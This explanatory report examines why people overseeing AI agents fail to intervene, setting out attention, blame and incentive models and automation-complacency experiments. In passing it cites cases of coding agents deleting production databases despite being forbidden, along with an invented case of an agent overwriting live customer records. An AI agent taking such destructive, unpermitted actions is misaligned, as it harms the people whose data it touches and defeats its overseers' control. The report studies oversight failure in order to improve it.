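# Why people overseeing AI agents fail to intervene: competing tasks, organisational pressure and the wish to build trust

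## What overseeing an AI agent involves and why overseers hold back

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by carrying out a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a company database. Agents make mistakes, some of them hard to undo, so the people who deploy them commonly rely on an overseer, a person whose job is to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Overseers sometimes don't step in even when they could, because other work has their attention, because their organisation pressures them not to stop the agent, or because they deliberately hold back to let the agent show what it does unaided. This report calls the last motive trust-building.

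In an invented example, an engineer at a payments company has a release due at six o'clock. While she repairs a broken build, four coding agents work on smaller jobs in other windows. She switched off their permission requests that morning because one appeared every minute or so. One agent is meant to speed up a slow report, but a wrong line in a settings file points it at the live customer database instead of the test copy. It starts rewriting a table, and the commands scroll past behind the window she is typing in. Some minutes later she glances over and recognises the table's name, but the test copy has a table of the same name, so the agent may be working there. Checking would take ten minutes. If she stops the agent and it was only changing the test copy, she will have to explain to her manager why the release is late. Her team also agreed on Monday to leave the agents alone this week,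 to find out which jobs they can finish without help. She decides to look again once the build works, and by then the agent has overwritten several thousand customer records.

The database part of the engineer's case has real precedents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public repositories. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's production database although the founder had forbidden any changes. In another, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Cases like the engineer's are the ones to study because she had several minutes to act, whereas no overseer can do much in nine seconds.

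### Approving, watching and reviewing

The engineer could have caught the mistake through an approval prompt, in which an agent asks a person for permission before taking an action. But the person who answers the prompts is often also the user, who wants the job finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The engineer went further and chose auto-approval, a setting that lets an agent act without asking each time.

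Overseers seem to rarely watch an agent while it works, although that is probably what most people picture when they hear the word "oversight". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning of their own accord while it ran, and the others skimmed it.

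These developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. Review is fine for code that nobody has used yet, but it comes too late if the agent has already changed a database. It also gets laborious when the reviewer wants to know how the agent arrived at its result. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test in which researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to reach an answer.

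People can also limit an agent before it starts, for instance by denying it access to certain files, which Passi and Singh call steering. Such a limit would have protected the engineer's customers without anyone having to intervene. But nobody foresees every mistake, and Passi and Singh point out that users who have to review every action lose much of an agent's practical value. Any workable arrangement therefore leaves periods when nobody is watching closely, and relies on a person reacting well when they do notice something.

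### The steps of an intervention

An intervention is any act that stops, pauses, corrects, overrides or escalates what the system is doing. To intervene successfully, the overseer has to notice that something is going on, judge it harmful enough to act on, have the authority to act, be willing to use it, and act in time. If any of these steps fails in a harmful run, the result is a missed failure. The opposite mistake is a needless stop, an intervention in a run that would have ended well. When the engineer glances at the window, she cannot tell which mistake she is about to make. The three pressures affect her largely because of that uncertainty, since if she knew that the table was live, she would presumably stop the agent whatever her manager thought.

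| Step | What the engineer needs | How the pressures get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To see the commands as they scroll past | Competing tasks keep her eyes on the build |
| Judge | To work out that the table is live | Competing tasks leave no ten minutes for checking; organisational pressure and trust-building raise the amount of evidence she wants before acting |
| Have the authority | Permission to stop any agent | Organisational pressure can leave her with a permission that exists only on paper |
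| Be willing | To accept a late release and a spoiled trial | Organisational pressure and trust-building both weigh against stopping |
| Act in time | To press the key before the agent finishes | Competing tasks delay the first look; trust-building favours waiting a little longer |

Records of incidents are a poor guide to the fourth step. Wang and colleagues sort their incidents into twelve kinds of failure, including errors that nobody notices, failures that leave people no meaningful chance to stop them, and attempted stops that do not work. They have no category for a person who sees the failure and could stop it but waits, because they coded only what the source reports made observable and left out intentions and mental states. Even a large count of incidents coded this way cannot show how often overseers hold back.

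### Being able to stop and being willing to

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. In its working definition of human oversight, one or more people deliberately monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that the risks require it. The aim is to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a particular job, and oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. For oversight to count as deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person for it and give them a place in the organisation. By that standard the engineer, a user with a stop key, is barely an overseer.

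In this account, oversight is a loop in which overseers monitor the agent, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and, if they do, monitor again to see what the intervention did. Doing nothing can be the right decision, so an observer cannot easily tell whether an inactive overseer is holding back or exercising good judgment.

Gaube and colleagues separate the overseer's capability to intervene from the feasibility of intervening. Capability includes authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination among them. Feasibility depends on the effort, expense and reputational harm a stop involves, how urgent the matter is, what damage a mistaken stop could do, and which policies apply. The distinction is useful because an organisation can raise capability and lower feasibility at the same time. For example, it can give every engineer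 written authority to stop any agent, but then make them spend an afternoon explaining each stop.

Willingness does not quite fit under capability, where Gaube and colleagues place it alongside skill. The engineer's reluctance comes mostly from the downsides they list under feasibility. If her company changed those, she would probably become more willing without any change in her character.

An earlier analysis deals with this more directly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

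- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing and which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through. This includes being in a position to keep her attention on the task.
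- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

The engineer has causal power, because she can intervene by pressing one key. She could gain epistemic access by spending ten minutes checking a log on her own screen. But she lacks self-control in this sense while the build has her attention. Once she has glanced over, she lacks intentions that fit the role, because she also has to ship a release and respect a trial. Self-control and fitting intentions therefore matter most for the three pressures. Sterz and colleagues illustrate self-control with a person who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's attention would wander. For intentions, they describe a manager who must guard against unfair selection by a hiring system but must also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the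 only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. They do not discuss trust-building, but it looks like a similar role conflict, because the engineer must both test her agents and guard against their mistakes.

Knowledge and power still matter. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to both, since a person with only seconds to respond may be unable to understand a warning or act on it. But they also observe that self-control often comes first, because someone who cannot pay attention never learns what she needed to know. A clearer display or a bigger stop button will probably help less against these pressures than one might hope.

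Why an overseer fails to intervene also affects how much she is to blame. Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as together sufficient for moral responsibility. On that view, an overseer is fully responsible if she sees the danger but keeps quiet to protect the schedule, but not if she misses it because the job demands more attention than a normal person can give.

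### The three pressures and their neighbours

Competing tasks weaken oversight largely through automation complacency, in which people check a system less because it has usually worked. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental literature, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Turning to other work is rational when a system is reliable, as Sterz and colleagues note, and the habit of not checking grows stronger if nothing bad happens for a while.

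The best-studied form of organisational pressure is production pressure, meaning pressure from deadlines, targets or superiors to keep work moving. Carayon's *Production Pressures* (2007) takes its definition from a 1994 survey of Californian anaesthesiologists, which described "overt or covert pressures and incentives on personnel" to put production ahead of safety. In that survey, 49% of respondents had seen an anaesthetist pressed to work in a way they considered unsafe. *Demands & Pressures*, from Canada's energy regulator, the National Energy Board, gives a similar account for industry and traces the problem to leaders who stress schedule and budget over working safely.

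Carayon also recounts a case study showing that people may be unwilling to use the authority they have to intervene. Management at a car plant told assembly-line workers that they could stop the line when they had a problem. Workers who did so were marked as the "weak link" and felt that they had let down the people further along the line, and in practice stopping was not an option. Reporting rules can also discourage intervention. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may leave a bad output alone if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it.

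There is less evidence about trust-building. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype because little was at stake, which is a different motive. Another worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where developers can experiment and learn how an agent behaves. This is closer to trust-building, and it shows that the motive is respectable, since a team that steps in at every doubtful moment never learns which doubts were justified. Mistakes in a sandbox do no harm, but the engineer's team was running its trial with a live database within the agent's reach.

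Many oversight failures have causes other than competing tasks, organisational pressure or the wish to build trust. A rough test is whether the overseer would have stepped in if she had had no other work, nothing to lose by stopping the agent and no trial to protect. Often she still would not have. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 participants overseeing agents' work who ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Other overseers lack the expertise to recognise an error, or have lost it. The more a system does, the less prepared the person overseeing it is for the moment when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it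 to agents. Displays can also make the relevant line hard to find. Or there may be too much to read, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls oversight saturation, and approvals become reflexive. From outside, saturation looks just like divided attention, but relieving the overseer of other work would not cure it.

Complacency is hardest to distinguish from automation bias, which means accepting a system's output despite contrary evidence, or instead of looking for any. A complacent overseer does not check, while one with automation bias may have contrary evidence in front of her and still accept the output. Parasuraman and Manzey found that attention is central to both and that the two overlap, so an experiment that gives people a second task may well produce both. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams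 as well as individuals.

### Where the evidence comes from

Knowledge of the three pressures comes from theory, controlled experiments, observation, surveys and reports of particular cases. Much of it concerns older automation and other workplaces, such as cockpits, operating theatres and assembly lines. Production pressure alone has a literature large enough for a systematic review, *Production pressure and its relationship to safety* (Hashemian and Triantis, 2023). Applying any of these findings to AI agents needs justification. As Wang and colleagues point out, earlier research on supervisory control studied trained operators of machines with a fixed function, while agents take open-ended tasks in plain language from ordinary users. An anaesthetist's reluctance to refuse a case probably resembles an engineer's reluctance to hold up a release, since both depend on how colleagues and superiors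 treat people who say no. Findings about how fast operators spot a failing gauge are a less reliable guide, because an agent's log lacks the known normal range that a gauge has.

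## What theory predicts about attention, blame and proving a system

Four simple models cover the three pressures. One describes how many agents a person can keep up with, two describe how blame and pay affect her decisions, and one describes how much a team learns by leaving an agent alone. All are small enough to work through by hand, so readers can easily see which assumption produces which result. The times, costs and probabilities are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic, except where they come from a named study.

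### How many agents one person can watch

The model of attention comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, asked how many robots one person could usefully run at once, and called that number the fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its work falls below an acceptable standard, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the work back up to that standard. Applied to agents, the formula is:

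agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent works acceptably for 12 minutes after each check, and a check takes 3 minutes. The overseer can check four other agents before the first needs checking again, so she can oversee at most 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. Each agent takes 3 minutes in every 15, or 20% of her time. The engineer at the payments company had four agents running. If they were like these, they would take 80% of her time and leave 12 minutes in each hour for the broken build. If the build needs half her time, she can oversee only two agents.

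The formula holds only if the agents are alike and run independently, every check takes the same time, and the overseer turns to each agent as soon as it needs attention. It also suits machines that do little harm when neglected. Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for instructions. If the user is late, she loses time. An agent with access to a live database may carry on after it has gone wrong, and a delay can then do far more damage.

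Suppose an agent shows a warning sign for 6 minutes before it takes an irreversible step. The overseer checks the agents in regular rounds and sees each one's state only at a single moment. With five agents, a round lasts 15 minutes, so the chance that she looks during the warning is 6/15, or 40%. With eight agents, a round lasts 24 minutes and the chance falls to 6/24, or 25%. So even an overseer who stays within the limit of five agents and does nothing else all day misses three warnings in five. To catch every one, she would need rounds of at most 6 minutes, which means two agents. If half her time goes to other work, a round of five agents takes 30 minutes and she catches one warning in five. The fan-out is the number of agents she can keep productive, so a manager would be wrong to treat it as the number she can oversee safely.

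Even as a measure of productivity the formula is optimistic, because it leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it for people who supervise several drones. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need her at once, one of them has to queue. A drone also waits when the operator has lost track of the situation and does not realise that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

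agents per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits an average of 3 minutes for the overseer, her limit falls from five agents to three (12/6 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction in a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones on a mission against air defences. Including waiting time cut predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the delay occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. In a highly automated version, which should have shortened the queues, capacity was still 36% below the prediction that ignored waiting. More automation seems to help less with noticing than with queueing, and competing tasks disrupt noticing first. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Supervising four agents would keep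 the engineer busier than that even before she worked on the build.

Interaction time is not really fixed either. Olsen and Wood suggest in *Fan-out* (2004) that it has at least four parts: working out which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two grow with the number of robots. If keeping track of five agents lengthens each check from 3 minutes to 4, the limit falls from five agents to four.

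Studies of one person controlling several vehicles don't provide a typical number to compare with these. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews such studies, whose estimates included five combat drones and up to twelve missiles that handled their own flight and navigation. The reviewers doubted that the studies could be meaningfully compared, and the figures shouldn't be applied to coding agents, because the studies differed in what they counted as control and in how much they automated.

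Neglect time can also be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich point out that simply slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. Auto-approval has a comparable effect on agents. After the engineer switched it on, her agents took up less of her attention but were no more competent.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that overseeing continuously running AI agents is a problem of allocating scarce attention. Part of the problem is deciding when an agent should pause and ask a person. Foster proposes weighing the delay and drained attention that an interruption causes against the risk of an irreversible error. An overseer who has noticed something odd faces a similar trade-off, which can be written as a threshold.

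### When stopping pays, and for whom

Let p be the probability that a run will fail if the overseer leaves it alone. Let C be the cost of a needless stop and L the loss from a missed failure. If she stops the run, she pays C only if it would have ended well, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C. If she lets it run, the expected cost is p × L. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

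p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless stop costs a company $1,000 and a missed failure costs it $99,000. The company then wants the overseer to stop the agent whenever the probability of failure is above 1%. But the overseer also faces personal consequences, such as an awkward conversation about the delay if she stops the agent needlessly and a share of the blame if she misses a failure. If she minds these equally, she stops the agent only when the probability of failure is above 50%. Between 1% and 50%, the company wants her to stop the agent, but she is better off waiting.

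At a probability of 10%, for instance, the expected costs are as follows:

| | If she stops the agent | If she lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 |
| Cost to the overseer | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |

Waiting saves her 4 and loses the company 9. She may choose it even if she is careful and knows the odds exactly. The run ends well nine times out of ten, and when it does, her decision looks sensible and the company has no reason to discover that it was a bad one.

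The overseer's threshold for stopping an agent depends only on the ratio between what she loses from a missed failure and what she loses from a needless stop. If the company doubles the penalty for missed failures but also complains twice as loudly about delays, her threshold stays the same. For her threshold to match the company's, an overseer who loses 5 from a missed failure should lose only about 0.05 from a needless stop. If she loses nothing from needless stops, her threshold drops to zero and she should stop an agent at the slightest doubt, which is more often than the company wants.

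The derivation assumes that an overseer is penalised for a stop only if it was needless. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether it was. If the engineer stops the agent in time, all her manager sees is a late release, and she is vindicated only if somebody reads the log. Suppose that her colleagues treat every stop as needless. Then she loses 5 by stopping, whether or not the agent was about to fail, and stopping benefits her overall only if p × 5 is greater than 5, which is impossible. An overseer in that position never stops anything, even when she is certain of a failure. This version may be more realistic for many workplaces, because a prevented failure leaves little evidence.

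The model also includes only two options for her, but often she could pause the agent and check. If a check settles the matter while the agent stands still, then at 10% it is worth up to 0.9 to the company and up to 0.5 to the overseer, since those are the losses from each one's best option without checking. A quick check would therefore suit both of them. But the engineer's check needed ten minutes on a release day, and the agent would have kept running in the meantime unless she paused it. Stopping an agent can also do damage, which the simple formula leaves out. For example, an agent interrupted halfway through rewriting a table may leave it in a worse state than before.

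Liability law can also change what an overseer stands to lose. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, model a manufacturer that decides how many situations its AI system can handle alone and a user who must sometimes intervene in the rest. They look for the division of liability between the two that is best for society. In terms of the threshold, making the user liable raises her L and so lowers the probability at which she steps in. But it presumably also weakens the manufacturer's reason to invest in a system that needs her less often, so the rule that makes the overseer most alert may not be the best one for society.

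### Paying people to stay vigilant

The threshold applies to an overseer who has already noticed a problem. Before that, she has to decide whether to look for problems, and looking takes effort that her employer usually cannot see.

Suppose an employer can observe only whether each task turned out well, and pays a reward R if it did. The system errs at rate e. Checking a task takes effort that the overseer values at c dollars, and a check always catches an error. If she checks, she earns R − c after subtracting the value of her effort. If she doesn't, she earns R only when the system is right, or R × (1 − e) on average. Checking is worthwhile for her only if R × e is at least c, so R must be at least c/e. If she values the effort of a check at $1, the minimum reward per task is $10 when the system errs 10% of the time and $100 when it errs 1% of the time.

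This is because she is paid mostly for work the system does well. At an error rate of 1%, checking changes the outcome of one task in a hundred, so it is worthwhile only if the reward at stake in that task outweighs the effort of checking all hundred.

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper of that name. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable. A rational employer may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

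The c/e illustration shows why those responses can be rational. An employer who gives up on oversight saves c/e per task and loses e × D, where D is the damage from one error. Oversight is therefore worth buying only if D is at least c/e². If the employer could see who was checking, it would pay only c per task, and oversight would be worth buying if D were at least c/e.

| Error rate | Reward needed per task | Smallest damage per error that justifies the reward | The same, if the employer could see the checking |
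|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 | $10 |
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

At an error rate of 1%, the employer in this model does better to let through an error that does $5,000 of damage, even though catching it would take only $100 of effort.

The illustration is cruder than the research because it treats checking as all or nothing, but it gets the main relationship right. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) let effort vary continuously, and assume that each extra bit of effort is more burdensome and catches less. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment must still grow at least in proportion to 1/e. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

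Yin and colleagues also ask whether a cleverer pay scheme could avoid the problem. They consider any payment that depends only on accuracy, including bonuses for whole batches, random spot checks and comparisons with other workers. For a risk-neutral worker, the payment must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/e, where e is the error rate. This growth is much slower, since the logarithm only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. But it is a lower bound, so an actual scheme may well cost more, and the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

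Yin and colleagues assume that payments are never negative, which rules out fines. In the illustration, a $100 fine for each missed error would motivate the overseer as well as a $100 reward for each good result, and it would cost the employer far less. But the assumption seems reasonable for most jobs, since few people would agree to pay $100 for overlooking a machine's error.

Yin and colleagues instead propose that the employer deliberately plant errors in a small, random share of the system's outputs and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects one. In the simplified example, if 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a $20 bonus gives the overseer an expected $1 per check, which is just enough to make up for her effort. The average cost is $1 per task, plus the cost of preparing the errors, and it stays the same however reliable the system becomes.

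The scheme works only if people cannot recognise the planted errors without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the system's output or reusing its past mistakes. They report that the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70% to 80% on two datasets. This result assumes that workers respond to pay exactly as the theory says, so it is not evidence about how real people behave. Planting errors is also easier in data labelling, the setting Yin and colleagues have in mind, than in an agent's live work, where a deliberate error could damage something like a customer database.

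The remedies in the Wharton summary are more organisational. Employers should reward oversight explicitly and ask people to judge when to trust the AI instead of having them check everything. They should also prefer systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because this can reduce the rewards they need to offer. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 tasks. If the errors could be anywhere, the employer must offer $100 on every task, or $100,000 in total. If they all fall within 100 tasks that the overseer can recognise, the error rate there is 10%, and a reward of $10 on each of those tasks costs $1,000. But today's agents may not fail in such recognisable places. The engineer's agent, for example, went wrong on a routine job because of one line in a settings file.

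*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces much of people's overreliance on AI to incentives that do not reward checking. In its model, overreliance is worst when checking is mentally demanding and the rewards are low. Incentives that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks. A complicated bonus scheme therefore adds to the demands on an overseer who is already short of attention.

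### Proving a system by leaving it alone

Building trust is a better reason not to intervene than avoiding blame or saving effort, because a team does learn something by leaving an agent alone, and it can use statistics to estimate how much.

If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. At a failure rate of 1%, the probability of 300 clean runs is about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it is lower. A team that sees 300 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, n clean runs put the failure rate below about 3/n at the same confidence, a result known as the rule of three (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3). Showing that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure among 300 runs raises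 the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

These are large numbers for a small team. If the engineer's four agents complete 20 jobs a day between them, her team's planned one-week trial would give 100 runs. If none failed, the team could conclude that the failure rate was below about 3%. A company with a stopping threshold of 1% would need three weeks without a failure. The team also wanted to know which jobs the agents could finish without help. With five kinds of job and 20 runs of each, a week without a failure would only show that the failure rate for each kind was below about 14%.

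The rule also requires that somebody knows whether each run was clean. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, 300 runs that look clean put the rate of detectable failures below 1%, but the true rate only below 2%. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that this is a real possibility, because its participants were confident about work with hidden defects. The trial runs must resemble the later ones as well. Three hundred small repairs in one codebase are little evidence about a large change in another, and an update to the underlying model arguably means the count has to restart.

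Interventions distort the count in a less obvious way. Suppose an overseer watches 300 runs, stops the ten that look most suspicious, and sees the other 290 end well. These results are consistent with any failure rate for the unsupervised agent from zero, if all ten stopped runs were harmless, to 3.3%, if all ten would have failed. If she had stopped ten runs at random, the other 290 would still be a fair sample, but by choosing the most suspicious ones she removed the runs that held most of the information about failures. She can conclude only that the agent rarely fails when somebody is there to stop its doubtful runs, which is little help to a company that wants to remove the overseer.

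Olsen and Wood found the same difference when they measured neglect time. They first estimated it by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress alone, but the estimates were consistently too high compared with actual use. Video showed that users redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, and set short goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to timing how long a robot stayed active between commands. The new measure fitted their formula better, but it reflects the user's caution as well as the robot's ability, so finding out what the robot would do alone still requires leaving it alone.

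So holding back can be worth something, and the threshold model can be used to estimate how much. At a 10% probability of failure, the company's expected loss is 9.9 if it lets the agent run and 0.9 if it stops it. The company should let the agent run only if it expects to learn something worth more than the difference, which is 9. Information is worth that much only if it changes later decisions.

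Suppose there is a 10% chance that an odd pattern in an agent's log always leads to failure, and a 90% chance that it never does. If the company always stops the agent when it sees the pattern, its expected loss is 0.9 each time. If it lets the agent run once, its expected loss is 9 higher on that occasion, but it learns whether to stop the agent in future. The experiment is worthwhile if the pattern will come up more than ten times after that. If a failure meant a loss of 9,900 instead of 99, the pattern would have to come up about 1,100 times. Even this example is unusually favourable to experimenting, because a single run shows whether the pattern leads to failure. When a pattern leads to failure only occasionally, one more run hardly changes what anyone believes.

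The calculation also assumes that there is no safer way to get the information. The engineer's team could have replayed the same commands on the test copy, or used shadow running, in which people record and compare an agent's decisions without carrying them out. Information that a team can easily get another way does not justify a live risk. L should also include the losses of any outsiders put at risk, as when a company tells the test driver of a self-driving car to wait before taking over. A company that counts only its own losses will be too willing to delay intervening.

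None of this supports the engineer's decision, because she could have learned what she needed to know from a log. Her team's agreement to leave the agents alone made sense for runs on the test copy, but it should have ended as soon as a live table might be involved.

### What the models leave out

All four models assume that overseers know more than they do, such as the probability that a run will fail, the system's error rate, or how long an agent can go unwatched. If an overseer believes that a system errs once in a thousand tasks when it really errs once in a hundred, the reward needed to make her check is $1,000 instead of $100. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' misjudgement of an AI system's ability changes their effort. In that model, whether a more capable system improves the joint result depends partly on what people believe about it. A long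 series of clean runs may leave an overseer overconfident even if the agent has improved.

The models of blame and pay also treat inattention as a choice. Some of it is, but an overseer who has every reason to check may still lack the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of her. Better pay might persuade her to put other work aside, but it cannot enable her to do two demanding things at once.

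These pressures add up. A check that takes effort worth $1 to the engineer on a quiet day might take effort worth $10 on the day of a release, and the reward needed to make her check a system with a 1% error rate then rises from $100 to $1,000. Success in a trial can have a similar effect. If a company responds to 300 clean runs by giving each person eight agents instead of five, her chance of catching the 6-minute warning falls from 40% to 25%, although the agents have not changed.

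Finally, the overseer in these models cares only about what happens to her. Most people would mind if several thousand customers lost their records, even if nobody blamed them for it. If the engineer's concern for the customers adds 95 to the 5 that a missed failure costs her personally, her threshold falls from 50% to just under 5%. That is still above the company's 1%, but she would now stop the agent at 10%. A model cannot be used to work out how much weight people give to such concerns under pressure.

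## Controlled experiments on overseers' attention and incentives

An experimenter can give two groups the same failures to catch, change one thing about one group's situation, and count what each group misses. If the laboratory task resembles the job, this is the best way to find out whether a pressure causes missed failures. Most of the relevant experiments concern attention. The older ones used flight simulations, and a recent one used a coding agent. Experiments on incentives are harder to interpret, mainly because they are less like an overseer's real position.

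### Monitoring a system alongside other work

The classic demonstration of automation complacency is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with 40 people in total. Participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people the routine detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, and for others the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently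 with either routine.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The constant routine caught 14 of the 16 for half of the people who had it and 9 for the other half, while the changeable routine switched between those two levels. When the routine missed a malfunction, the light above the gauges stayed green, and the only sign was a pointer that had shifted from the middle of its scale. Participants had ten seconds to notice it and press the right key.

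The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the eleven ten-minute blocks that followed. After the fourth block, people with the changeable routine caught more than 80% of its failures, while the constant-routine group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant-routine group then improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

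Among people with a constant routine, those whose routine missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did about as badly as those whose routine missed 2, and the difference was not significant. Each group had only about six people, so the comparison could have detected only a large difference and is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that an agent's predictability may make its overseer less vigilant, even if the agent errs fairly often.

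The word "complacency" is perhaps unfair to these participants. The experimenters told them to focus on the other two tasks because the monitoring was now automated, but also told them that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The participants followed the first instruction at the expense of the second, as an engineer might if her manager asked her to ship a release and monitor four agents.

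In another study in the same report, participants did two tasks by hand while software did a third, and the experimenters asked them to report, at the end of a ten-minute block, any odd behaviour by the software. They reported 50% of the oddities when the software was tracking the target, 40% when it was monitoring the gauges, and 25% when it was managing the fuel. Each figure comes from six people, and some of them may have noticed oddities but forgotten them by the end of the block.

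Being busy does not explain all of this. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which eighty students kept a symbol aligned with a moving target, signalled when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a danger zone. Half of them had an automated aid that indicated when and how to respond, and the other half did the same work without it. On 6 of the 100 events, the aid failed to indicate that a response was needed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41%), while equally busy students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

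Poor monitoring seems to require both other work and a system that usually does the watching. People did well in the 1993 experiments when they had automation but no other task, and in Skitka's when they had several tasks but no automation. The comparison is rough because the experiments and participants were different, but it suggests that an employer could help an overseer by taking away her other work or by giving her some of the watching to do herself.

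Skitka's students underrated the aid, at least consciously, estimating that it alerted them to 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They also gained little from relying on it to watch for events. They tracked no better than the unaided students, found the session just as difficult and reported just as much effort. These results fit poorly with the model of paying for vigilance, in which people skip checks to save effort, and some of the students may have stopped looking without deciding to.

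In another six events, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. The students knew the instruments were always right and the aid could be wrong, yet they followed the aid in an average of 3.92 of the six events. The contrary evidence was on the same screen, so this is automation bias. Someone overseeing an agent could make the same mistake by accepting the agent's claim that it is working on a test copy when the log shows the address of the live database.

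Overall, students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, it gained them about 11 correct responses. But on the 12 where it was silent or wrong, they got only 5.6 right, while the unaided students got 11.8. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. This tradeoff is probably sharper with AI agents, since many of their ordinary errors waste a few minutes and a rare one can destroy a database.

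Warning people that a system is fallible does not seem to be enough, since both experiments included such a warning. Employers cannot rely on experience either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that experts also become complacent.

It is harder to say how large these effects would be for someone overseeing AI agents. Even the better routine in the 1992 report failed about every five minutes. If four coding agents together complete 20 jobs a day and fail at 1% of them, their overseer will face about one failure per working week. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could remain a problem with automation that was between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test it. Unlike a shifted pointer, a mistake in an agent's work is often not easy to recognise even when somebody looks at it. On the other hand, the participants risked nothing by missing a malfunction,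 whereas an engineer has customers to worry about.

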